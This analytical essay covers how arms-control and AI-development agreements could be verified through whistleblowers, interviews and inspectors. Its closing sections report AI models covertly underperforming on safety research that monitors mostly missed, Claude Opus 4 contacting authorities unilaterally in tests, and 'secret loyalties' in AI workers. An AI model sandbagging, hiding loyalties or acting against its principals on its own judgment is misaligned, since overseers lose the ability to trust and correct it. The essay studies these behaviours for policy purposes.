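The case for citizen reporting depends on five claims: a large violation needs many people, some of them know what they are working on, some of those object, the objectors can reach inspectors safely, and the inspectors can act. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, reassessed the idea after politicians and academics had ignored it for years and set out similar conditions for success.

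Melman had good grounds for his claim about numbers. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that each took about 400,000 hours of labour to build. That many missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and one defector could reveal the whole effort.

Hiding weapons that already exist takes far fewer people. Melman asked three teams of civilians to plan how to cheat on disarmament. One team concluded, and Melman agreed, that the best chance was to hide weapons while disarmament was still getting under way. The same team described weapons that as few as six men could operate. Portnoy similarly argued that a cheat would need many thousands of people to upset the balance if the superpowers each kept more than 1,500 missiles, whereas if they agreed to have none, a small group might assemble three or four suitcase bombs.

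This is a problem for Rotblat (1993), who wanted citizen reporting mainly for a total ban. In *Societal Verification*, he thought that technical inspection could already police cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals, but not to zero. Citizens would therefore be needed most when a dangerous violation might involve the fewest of them. He argued that even maintaining a hidden arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities. That is probably true of a large arsenal kept for decades, but less so of a few bombs kept for a few years.

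Participants may also not know what they are making. Melman conceded that American factory workers often made parts without knowing their purpose. He proposed that inspectors publish lists of suspicious signs, such as parts made to the unusually strict tolerances of missile gyroscopes. Portnoy suggested advertising these signs in technical journals. A cheat could also use such a list to learn what to disguise, though some workers would still see through the disguise. In one case Melman describes, inspecting officers wouldn't enter a leather tannery because of the smell, but anyone who worked there could have told them that people were making small arms inside.

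### The 1958 opinion poll

In March 1958, the sociologist William Evan organised a poll for Melman's book on whether people would report violations. Interviewers asked 3,629 people in six countries whether they favoured a worldwide organisation to make sure that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles, whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether they would personally report someone they knew to be making forbidden weapons.

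| Country | Sample | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Scientists and engineers are the people most likely to recognise secret weapons work. Across the six countries, 84% of them said they would report a violation, compared with 69% of everyone else, but the sample included only 51 scientists and engineers. In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report.

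The poll is weak evidence of what people would do. Portnoy noticed that the last question asked about "someone" making weapons, which may have led many people to imagine a criminal rather than their own government. The American answers support his suspicion. More Americans promised to report violations than favoured inspection, and many explained that citizens should obey the law. Some who opposed inspection said the Russians couldn't be trusted.

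The samples were also unrepresentative. Women made up only about a quarter of the Indian sample, 43% of the Japanese sample were college graduates, and no Communist country took part. Evan himself doubted that answers about such a novel, hypothetical duty could reliably predict behaviour. A 1964 survey in Norway also found overwhelming support, but its respondents risked just as little by answering.

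Melman replied that even if only half of those in favour acted, inspectors would have massive support. Inspectors could manage with far less. If 1,000 people knew about a violation and resembled Evan's respondents, about 700 would promise to report it. If only one in 100 of those kept the promise, inspectors would have seven witnesses.

Real programmes, including Biopreparat, have often produced fewer. Melman's book covers secret arms production in Weimar Germany and Palestine, where strong ideological support helped keep the work hidden. He called this attitude an "evasion mentality" and admitted that where it was common, no inspection system would be safe.

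### Reaching inspectors who can act

Early supporters of the idea suggested several ways to report violations. Bohn proposed telephone offices that could take anonymous calls despite wiretapping. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wanted every household to have a free radio transmitter tuned to the inspectors' wavelength. Portnoy preferred Melman's postal system because governments were more likely to accept it.

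Test letters would show whether mail was getting through, and Melman hoped that special inks and envelopes would reveal tampering. Senders could also leave their letters unsigned. But Rotblat proposed that inspectors ignore anonymous reports, to keep out hoaxes. This seems a mistake, since inspectors don't need to know who wrote a letter to check the location it gives for a secret factory.

Inspectors also need the power to investigate. Melman wanted them to have unrestricted access to places and people. Without it, a citizen's report could lead to nothing, as when Frits Veerman's warnings about A. Q. Khan were ignored.

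Even proof of a violation may not be enough to deter cheating. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the possibility that the risk of detection would not deter a cheat who expected to gain more than he lost. The Americans in Szilard's story have the same worry, because they don't doubt that informants would expose violations but aren't sure that their own country would cancel the treaty in response. The Russians answer that they can deal only with Americans' distrust of Russia, not with their distrust of the American government.

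The story's solution is to define ten levels of armament in advance. A wronged country could go back up a level or two instead of having to choose between tolerating the violation and scrapping the whole treaty. A common fund would compensate countries for trade they lost when they imposed sanctions on smaller violators.

Some invented numbers show how the five claims combine. Suppose 10,000 people work on a violation and 5% of them know what it is. If a tenth of those who know object, a tenth of the objectors find a safe way to report, and inspectors act on half the reports, then inspectors would act on 2.5 reports on average. For a project of 50 people who all knew its purpose, they would act on 0.25 if the other rates were the same. The smaller project would have a two-hundredth of the staff but produce a tenth as many of these reports, because a larger share of its staff would know about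 the violation.

### Rotblat's treaty clause

Interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s, as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave governments another way to check on each other, according to Bansak (2012). Rotblat revived the idea in a 1992 article and a 1993 book chapter, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed and the case of Iraq showed how much ordinary nuclear inspections could miss.

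Under his legal design, a treaty clause would require every member to pass a national law giving each citizen the right and the civic duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. Reporting would no longer be treason, because the country's own law would require it. Before searching any buildings, inspectors could also test a government's good faith by checking whether it had passed the law.

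A right to report protects people who already want to report, while a duty also puts pressure on those who would rather not. Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that for serious wrongdoing, such pressure can work better than a reward. But if silence is a crime, as Bohn proposed, an engineer who reports after two years of silence must also confess to an offence, so the law would need to promise immunity to people who report late.

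Rotblat also wanted scientists to set up watchdog organisations. These would keep a register of experts, note who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and identify institutions that recruited more young engineers than their declared work needed. Such signs often have innocent explanations, but inspectors could use them to decide where to ask questions.

### Objections to citizen reporting

Many people would feel disloyal reporting their own country to foreigners. Portnoy expected that if a government required people by law to report violations but secretly ordered them to keep quiet, most would do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Rotblat answered that people already have loyalties to family, profession and nation, and that the threat of nuclear war meant they also needed a loyalty to mankind. He was appealing for this loyalty more than predicting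 it, and he accepted that developing it would take a great deal of education.

Portnoy argued that reporting would be patriotic if leaders persuaded their people that the treaty served the national interest. Such a campaign would also make it harder for the government to cheat later, because its own officials would be confused about the real policy.

Fear is a harder problem. Melman conceded that if the Soviet system did not change, inspectors there could expect little help from the public. Rotblat argued that if Iraq under Saddam Hussein refused to join the treaty, other countries would assume that it wanted a bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices, which would make reporting easier. But Iraq had already joined one nuclear treaty and cheated, and an office is of little use to someone afraid to be seen entering it. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free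 World (NWFW)*, a review of Rotblat's book, points out that defectors had provided information even from Iraq.

Portnoy thought governments would struggle to suppress informants, since any evidence of suppression would indicate a violation. He also cited a 1960 exchange in which a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. He may have been sincere, or he may have expected that few Soviet citizens would dare to report anything.

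Inspectors might also receive many false reports, some from a cheating government that wanted to discredit the system. Rotblat compared these to hoax bomb threats, which societies had learned to live with. He suggested checking each informant's good faith and punishing deliberate lies. Portnoy pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953. It rejected about 95% without asking the accused government to comment, and sent only about 18 cases on to ministers or a court.

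Portnoy wanted to screen reports of arms violations in a similar way. A rival government would first compare each report with its satellite images and other intelligence. If the report still looked serious, the accused government would have to explain itself or face sanctions. The plan's weakness is that it would give the rival a stream of letters about military sites, including legal sites. Portnoy recognised the danger of constant disputes and recommended using citizens' reports at first only to supplement other methods.

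The duty could also encourage people to spy on each other. Rotblat observed that even children learn not to tell tales, and hoped that legal approval would remove the stigma. Portnoy thought Soviet citizens might be more willing to report because they had a tradition of helping to enforce the law. But a government could use the same habit against dissidents. Limiting the duty to treaty violations and sending reports to international inspectors instead of the police would reduce this danger.

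### Smartphones and satellite images

In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, then the US State Department's acting under secretary for arms control, suggested that the public's phones and tablets could help verify treaties. Many of these devices contain motion sensors. If thousands of them shook at almost the same moment, the pattern might reveal an earthquake or a secret nuclear test. She also wondered whether a government could prove its innocence by challenging its citizens to look for hidden missiles.

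Gottemoeller had some reason for optimism. In 2009 a US defence research agency offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red balloons around the country. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found them all in under nine hours, using social networks and rewards for recruiting other searchers. But the balloons were in plain view, unlike a hidden missile. Gottemoeller acknowledged technical, legal and political barriers, including the risk that governments would manipulate the results.

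A phone owner needs no secret knowledge and may run less risk than an insider, but a phone can detect only physical signs. The same is true of the independent investigators who now study commercial satellite images. Al-Sayed and her colleagues, who organised a workshop on the subject at Princeton University in 2023, note that most of these investigators work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to examine countries their own governments already suspect. Rotblat wanted citizens to watch their own governments, and Al-Sayed and her colleagues warn that public monitoring without this purpose may increase mistrust between countries.

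### Has any treaty adopted the duty?

No arms-control treaty appears to have required citizens to report violations by their own state. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a partial precedent, because it requires member states to make it a crime for people to do what the treaty forbids. But it doesn't require them to criminalize failure to report violations or to protect people who report them.

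Campaigners have drafted a fuller version, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. The text held by the United Nations has separate sections on the responsibility to report violations and on protection for people who provide information. *Annex VII Model NWC* (2015) lists citizen reporting among its verification methods, alongside remote sensors. TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers* adds that informants would have a right of asylum.

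The best opportunity so far came in 2017, when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Mian, Glaser and a colleague proposed adding a "Rotblat clause", but the negotiators did not agree to it. The governments that left it out had no nuclear weapons of their own to hide, because no nuclear-armed country took part in the talks.

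## How would an AI agreement use insiders to check compliance?

Proposals for AI agreements rely less on ordinary citizens than Rotblat's did. Inspectors would seek out the people most likely to know about a violation instead of waiting for citizens to write to them.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on devices in or around the chips, many of which nobody has yet built or tested against a determined cheat. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. These could begin sooner, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

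Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation by accident, perhaps by contradicting a colleague's account of last month's work. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence even if the suspected government refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of practice, because an international body with its own spies would be a new threat to every member. Countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

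Different violations have different witnesses, and a hidden data centre has the widest range of them:

| Violation | Who might know, besides the officials who ordered it |
|---|---|
| False statements about declared work | Researchers and engineers on that work |
| Secret work at a known data centre | The secret project's researchers; staff who manage the chips |
| A hidden data centre | The project's researchers; builders, guards and maintenance staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

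People could also protect the monitoring devices. A government that wanted to defeat the devices would need specialists in hardware security, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors could plausibly meet most of the leading ones.

### A meeting that everyone attends

An employee under close surveillance can't safely send even an encrypted message, since a camera may be recording her screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that she talk to inspectors in person, in a building they control near her office. If only whistleblowers went there, a visit would expose them. The agreement would therefore require the employer to send relevant staff regularly, for visits of equal length, so that her manager would know she had gone but not what she had said.

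A company might leave an unhappy engineer off the staff list it gives inspectors, or send an impostor to an interview. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask interviewees questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. Anyone who took part in the deception could also report it during the visit.

An employee may know something important without realising it. Suppose she spent March training a new model on a group of chips, but her company declares that the chips were serving customers that month. She would notice the lie if she saw the declaration, but the company would not want inspectors to read it, because it might contain valuable code.

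Baker and colleagues propose putting the declaration on a personal computer in a guarded room. An employee reads the parts about her own work while representatives of both sides sit where they can't see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors learn no trade secrets, and the company can't see what she is checking.

The company might still show its staff an honest declaration and use a false one for the inspectors' other checks. To prevent this, the inspectors would copy a cryptographic hash of the declaration from the computer. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash. If the copied hash matches the hash of the declaration used in the other checks, the two declarations are almost certainly the same.

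The two sides would agree in advance what inspectors may ask. An employee could tell her employer if inspectors pressed her for secrets, which would also give the company some protection. Such rules might have prevented part of the dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, when one of the dismissed researchers said talking to the outside evaluator METR was his job.

Baker and colleagues concede that a project might defeat these checks if it compartmentalised its work well and all its accomplices were loyal enough to lie. The meetings would also miss a hidden site whose staff were on nobody's list, although some of the staff's former colleagues would still attend.

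### Why whistleblowers and spies come first

Only eight of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue target covert projects. Most of the others, such as reviewing a company's code, work only if inspectors already know which organisation or chips to examine. The catalogue ranks the eight by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, with whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering on known suspects and then on unknown ones.

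Scher argues that whistleblower channels and intelligence gathering are well established and could find a project nobody suspected, even though AI research leaves few physical traces. Unlike intelligence gathering, whistleblower channels are also cheap and hard to use for repression. However, neither method has been tested against a covert AI project, and both have missed large weapons programmes for years.

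The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes the anonymous channels and family asylum that Scher recommends. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. A government would violate the treaty if it dismissed, imprisoned or prosecuted any of them, or restricted their movements, because of a report made in good faith. Other members would also issue safe-conduct travel documents.

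A promise not to retaliate against insiders who report violations might not cover China's current travel limits, because those limits apply to some researchers before they have reported anything. The limits could still stop an engineer from reaching the country that had offered her asylum.

Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions of a known company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts in a similar way. Scher expects the statements to fail against a highly competent cheat, who could presumably choose the signers. But if an honest employee refused to sign, inspectors would have a reason to ask why.

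National leaders could also declare publicly that working on a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their replies filled almost 700 pages and described illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. The order worked partly because Schlesinger was new and wanted to know. A leader who had approved a covert project could make this declaration without meaning it, though it might still confuse the people running the project.

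### The trouble with lie detectors

Interviews would be more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, which measure signs of stress such as pulse and sweating. Scher suggests funding research into better methods and thinks even a weak sign of lying could justify a closer look.

But scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council gave the example of a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. Even a fairly accurate test, if set to catch eight of the spies, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Guilty people can also pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

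Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing a working test because governments could abuse it. For example, the managers of a covert project could use it on every employee who came back from the inspectors' building.

### Interviews in Iraq

United Nations inspectors had unusually strong powers to interview Iraqi scientists. In November 2002 the Security Council authorised them to question anyone in private and to take people and their families out of Iraq for interviews. Scientists might speak more freely if their families were safe.

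The inspectors never took anyone abroad. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said his team would not abduct people or serve as a defection agency. A scientist who agreed to leave would probably still have had parents, brothers and cousins in Iraq.

Private interviews inside the country also went slowly, because many scientists insisted on having a tape recorder or an Iraqi official in the room. By 7 March 2003, Blix's team had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix told the Security Council that he would soon request interviews abroad. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

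Interviews did help with narrower questions. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. Nuclear inspectors questioned the Iraqis involved, studied their drawings and records, and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

The Iraqi scientists who denied that the country had stockpiles were telling the truth, but American officials did not believe them. President George W. Bush said in January 2003 that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of scientists who cooperated with inspectors. If that was true, scientists had reason to refuse private interviews even if Iraq had nothing to hide, so a refusal was weak evidence of guilt. Interviews are of little use to a government that treats both refusals and denials as proof of lying.

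### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders work in their offices, which gives some idea of how resident inspectors might operate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive details but can't veto publication.

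OpenAI followed a month later with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may also tell the public about the limits on its work, so readers can judge what it could not check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

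In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. The pilot still seems better than the terms METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on a new model (METR, 2026).

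These assessors are invited by the companies to study the safety of the models they are shown, not to look for breaches of a development limit. Governments could make such access compulsory under a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant.

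Even compulsory auditors could not enter a building that nobody had declared, so Scher lists them among the methods for known organisations. They might notice indirect signs of a hidden site, such as a group of engineers leaving together without saying where they are going. The draft treaty would also provide for tracking the employment of people who had worked on restricted research, so inspectors could ask where those engineers went.

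### What should inspectors do with a tip?

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a country has a covert project. If it has one, they expect a 50% chance of receiving a tip within the year. If it has none, they still expect a 5% chance of a false tip from someone who is mistaken or has a grudge.

Among 1,000 such countries, 50 would have a project, and 25 of those would produce a tip. The other 950 would produce about 48 false ones. So 25 of roughly 73 tips would be true, and one tip should raise the inspectors' estimate from 5% to about 34%:

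**0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34**

If the chance of a secret project to build superintelligence is 34%, the country is still probably innocent, so sanctions would be hard to justify. But that chance is far too high to ignore, so the inspectors need to go and look.

If inspections detect 80% of real projects and never report one that doesn't exist, more than a quarter of inspections prompted by a tip would find a project, compared with one in 25 if inspectors chose countries at random. Finding nothing would lower the estimated chance that the country has a secret project from 34% to about 10%, which might stop a nervous rival from abandoning the agreement.

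Ignoring tips would also make later ones less valuable. Insiders take a risk when they report, and many would stop reporting if nothing came of it. If the chance of a true tip fell from 50% to 10% while false tips stayed as common, the next tip would raise the estimate only from 5% to about 10%.

Under the draft treaty, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. The executive council can then order an inspection, but the United States or China can block it. Once the council agrees, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A day is probably too short to remove thousands of chips unseen, but it is long enough to delete files.

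The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better voting rule. If one member requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member has ever requested one, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by automatically triggering an inspection whenever a tip met a published standard of detail. Random inspections of other sites would help hide which inspections followed a tip.

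If tips automatically triggered inspections, a rival could send false ones to get its experts into military sites. The draft would limit the harm by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and inspectors could start with smaller steps. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating particular staff or buildings more closely, and in extreme cases demanding that suspect chips be switched off. Asking first is sensible when a declared company's figures are inconsistent, but it would warn the managers of a hidden site.

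### Does paying informants amount to espionage?

Scher and colleagues left payments to whistleblowers out of their draft. They note that governments could offer them, but that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. The SEC, whose rewards Scher would copy, enforces its own country's law, while an AI inspectorate would be offering money to people whose government might call them traitors.

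There would be grounds for this suspicion. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In January 2003 an Iraqi physicist, Faleh Hassan, publicly accused an American inspector of offering to get him out of the country by arranging medical treatment for his wife. Asylum has also been used for espionage. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the United States, along with their families, to help its intelligence work.

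The best answer to the objection is that a whistleblower is not a traitor if her own government has agreed that she may report, which is the idea behind Rotblat's treaty clause. Baker and colleagues think governments might accept formal programmes as legitimate for this reason, and even help staff to meet inspectors. It would help if rewards came from a common fund that paid American and Chinese informants equally. The fund should pay only for reports of confirmed violations, and never for code or model weights.

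Consent on paper would not reassure every engineer, because the draft treaty requires the shared inspectorate to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer's report could reach Beijing as soon as it reached Washington. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but if only 50 people knew about a project, its managers might guess from the details who had talked.

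Baker and colleagues suggest hiring citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, which might make the process look less like spying. The draft would also need to let the inspectorate keep a report secret from the accused government, at least until inspectors had arrived at the site. Otherwise an engineer might prefer to take her evidence to a foreign intelligence service, which could pay her for trade secrets as well.

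## What changes when AI systems do the work of the staff?

Most of the people who understand a covert project well enough to expose it are the researchers and engineers who build its models. AI systems already do part of that work at the leading companies. As they take over more of it, fewer people have to know about the project.

The middle estimate for a covert project was 250 people who know what they are working on, 200 of them technical. Suppose AI lets 20 engineers do the work of those 200, and the project keeps its 50 managers, officials and guards. Only 70 people would then know what they are working on. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, the chance of exposure over three years would fall from 53% to 19%.

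Mass refusal would also be less of a threat to a project. If there were 5,000 qualified researchers, a project that needed 200 of them would run short if more than 96% refused, but one that needed only 20 would run short only if more than 99.6% did. Looking for missing researchers would work badly as a way to find the project. In the earlier example, recruiting 20 people would raise the number who drop out of sight in a year from 500 to only 518, and a rise that small could easily be chance.

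A smaller staff is also cheaper to keep quiet. The $1.25 billion needed to promise 250 people $5 million each would be enough to promise 70 people almost $18 million each, so inspectors would have to offer much larger rewards.

Projects would also have less need for compartmentalisation, which slows work down. Richard Feynman's group at Los Alamos worked faster once its members knew what they were calculating, but each of them could then reveal more. A manager could tell a thousand copies of an AI model everything the project had learned, and none of them would have family or friends to confide in.

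### Chips instead of experts

Until AI systems can do AI research, a covert project needs both experts and chips. After that, Scher writes, it needs only chips, though it would also need the weights of a capable enough model. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-equipped state from stealing the weights, and a state with its own AI companies might not have to steal them.

The weights of a model that can do AI research would be worth more to a thief than weights have been in the past. A stolen model used to be of little help in building the next one. A model that can do research supplies some of the necessary know-how, so a project that stole one might need fewer experienced defectors.

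A development limit would therefore be easier to verify if it came before such models existed. Scher suggests that an agreement could keep code below 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. These rules wouldn't affect models that companies have already trained. For those, Scher considers letting chips run only approved models, but methods for making a model refuse forbidden research, or for confirming that it is incapable of it, are not yet robust.

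AI workers also need chips, so a project short of chips would have fewer left for experiments. Replacing people with AI leaves fewer staff who could expose a project, but the chips the AI needs may make the project easier to find. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

### How far has this gone?

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do such work is the time horizon, from METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a month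 of full-time work in about September 2027 and a year in autumn 2028.

Those are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is probably more like these tasks than like programming. If so, AI will replace ordinary engineers first, and a covert project will still depend on the few people with good research judgement, whose refusal would hurt it most.

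METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

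Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet an obstacle.

None of these figures shows how few people could run a frontier project. Companies whose engineers have become more productive have mostly kept them and done more work, and DeepSeek's contributor list grew while its staff already relied on AI for programming.

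In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He was using the term more loosely than Mowshowitz, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He had also said on the company's podcast that AI agents control part of its computing power, though the lab has not said how much, and choose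 which experiments to run, but that full self-improvement is still far off (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*).

The two accounts may both be true. The lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the report covers only the first. AI can also contribute a lot to each advance without making advances more frequent, if it mostly does work that people used to do. That would disappoint a company in a race but greatly help a covert project, which could keep the same pace with fewer people. The 88% figure doesn't rule this out, since one engineer might direct dozens of code changes a day.

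### Who would still know?

Even a heavily automated project would need some people. No such project is known, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| People | Their work | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and officials | Approve and pay for the project | Its aim and its illegality, but few technical details |
| Senior researchers | Choose directions and check the AI's work | Almost everything |
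| Operators | Keep the chips and network running | The site's location and size, and probably that it trains AI |
| Builders | Construct or convert the site | Its location, power supply and cooling, but not its purpose |
| Suppliers | Provide chips, power and equipment | What they delivered, perhaps to a false name |
| Security staff | Guard the site and watch the others | Who works there and that it is secret, but perhaps not why |

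Leaders and senior researchers could give the most complete account, but they would also be the most committed to the project. Operators may be the most promising witnesses because they would know enough to make a report worth checking and would have had less say in starting the project.

Automating research would do little to reduce the number of builders and suppliers. In the middle estimate, about 1,000 people help the project without knowing what it is. That is four times the number who know, and it would be about 14 times if only 70 people knew. Legal protection for contractors, which California's SB 53 does not provide, would therefore matter more. Inspectors would also need to tell electricians and cooling engineers which signs to look for, much as Seymour Melman proposed for missile parts in 1958.

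### A workforce that always obeys

Automation could also remove people who would have refused to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and officials have resigned instead of following orders they thought were wrong. A leader would no longer have to persuade such people if he could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him.

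Davidson and colleagues are mainly worried about coups and about AI more capable than today's, but one of their scenarios would fit a covert AI project well. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers say these would harm productivity. The system then carries out orders that are unethical but legal. A secret state project could be in the same position if the government had signed an agreement but never made it national law.

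AI workers might also be easier to deceive. Davidson and colleagues expect them to know less than people do about what is going on around them, and note that managers could train them on false claims. If managers falsely said that the treaty had ended, an engineer might ask a friend at the ministry about it, but a model on a sealed network could not check.

However, human refusal has been a fairly weak check on secret projects. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, and the bomb went ahead without him. If AI systems replaced the staff, losing the people who join and later change their minds, as Ken Alibek did, would probably matter more than losing those who refuse.

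Obedient AI workers also pose a risk to their managers. Davidson and colleagues describe "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. They think company leaders are the most likely to create them, but a foreign government with a few insiders might also be able to. A single spy could then make every AI worker in the project a spy as well.

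### Could an AI system refuse, or report its managers?

Baker and colleagues suggest training AI models to report violations of an agreement. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI research systems refuse to bypass security measures or build secret loyalties into other models. If such training worked, the AI systems that replaced human staff would also replace them as witnesses.

Developers have so far been wary of models that report people. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about apparent serious wrongdoing when it had the tools to do so and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model openly decline to help, but tells it to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now,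 partly because the model's judgement is not good enough. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has likewise told them not to enforce laws or morals on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing.

These policies concern unauthorised reports. A treaty could create an authorised channel, much as Rotblat wanted to do for citizens, and require developers to train their models to use it.

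A model may also resist without telling anyone. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as making AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop, and the company did not find its exact cause.

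The managers of a covert project might miss such resistance too. But GPT-6 Astra worked better on research to make AI more capable, which is what a covert project would want from it. OpenAI's finding shows that a model can quietly hold back, but it gives no reason to expect a model to do so on behalf of a treaty.

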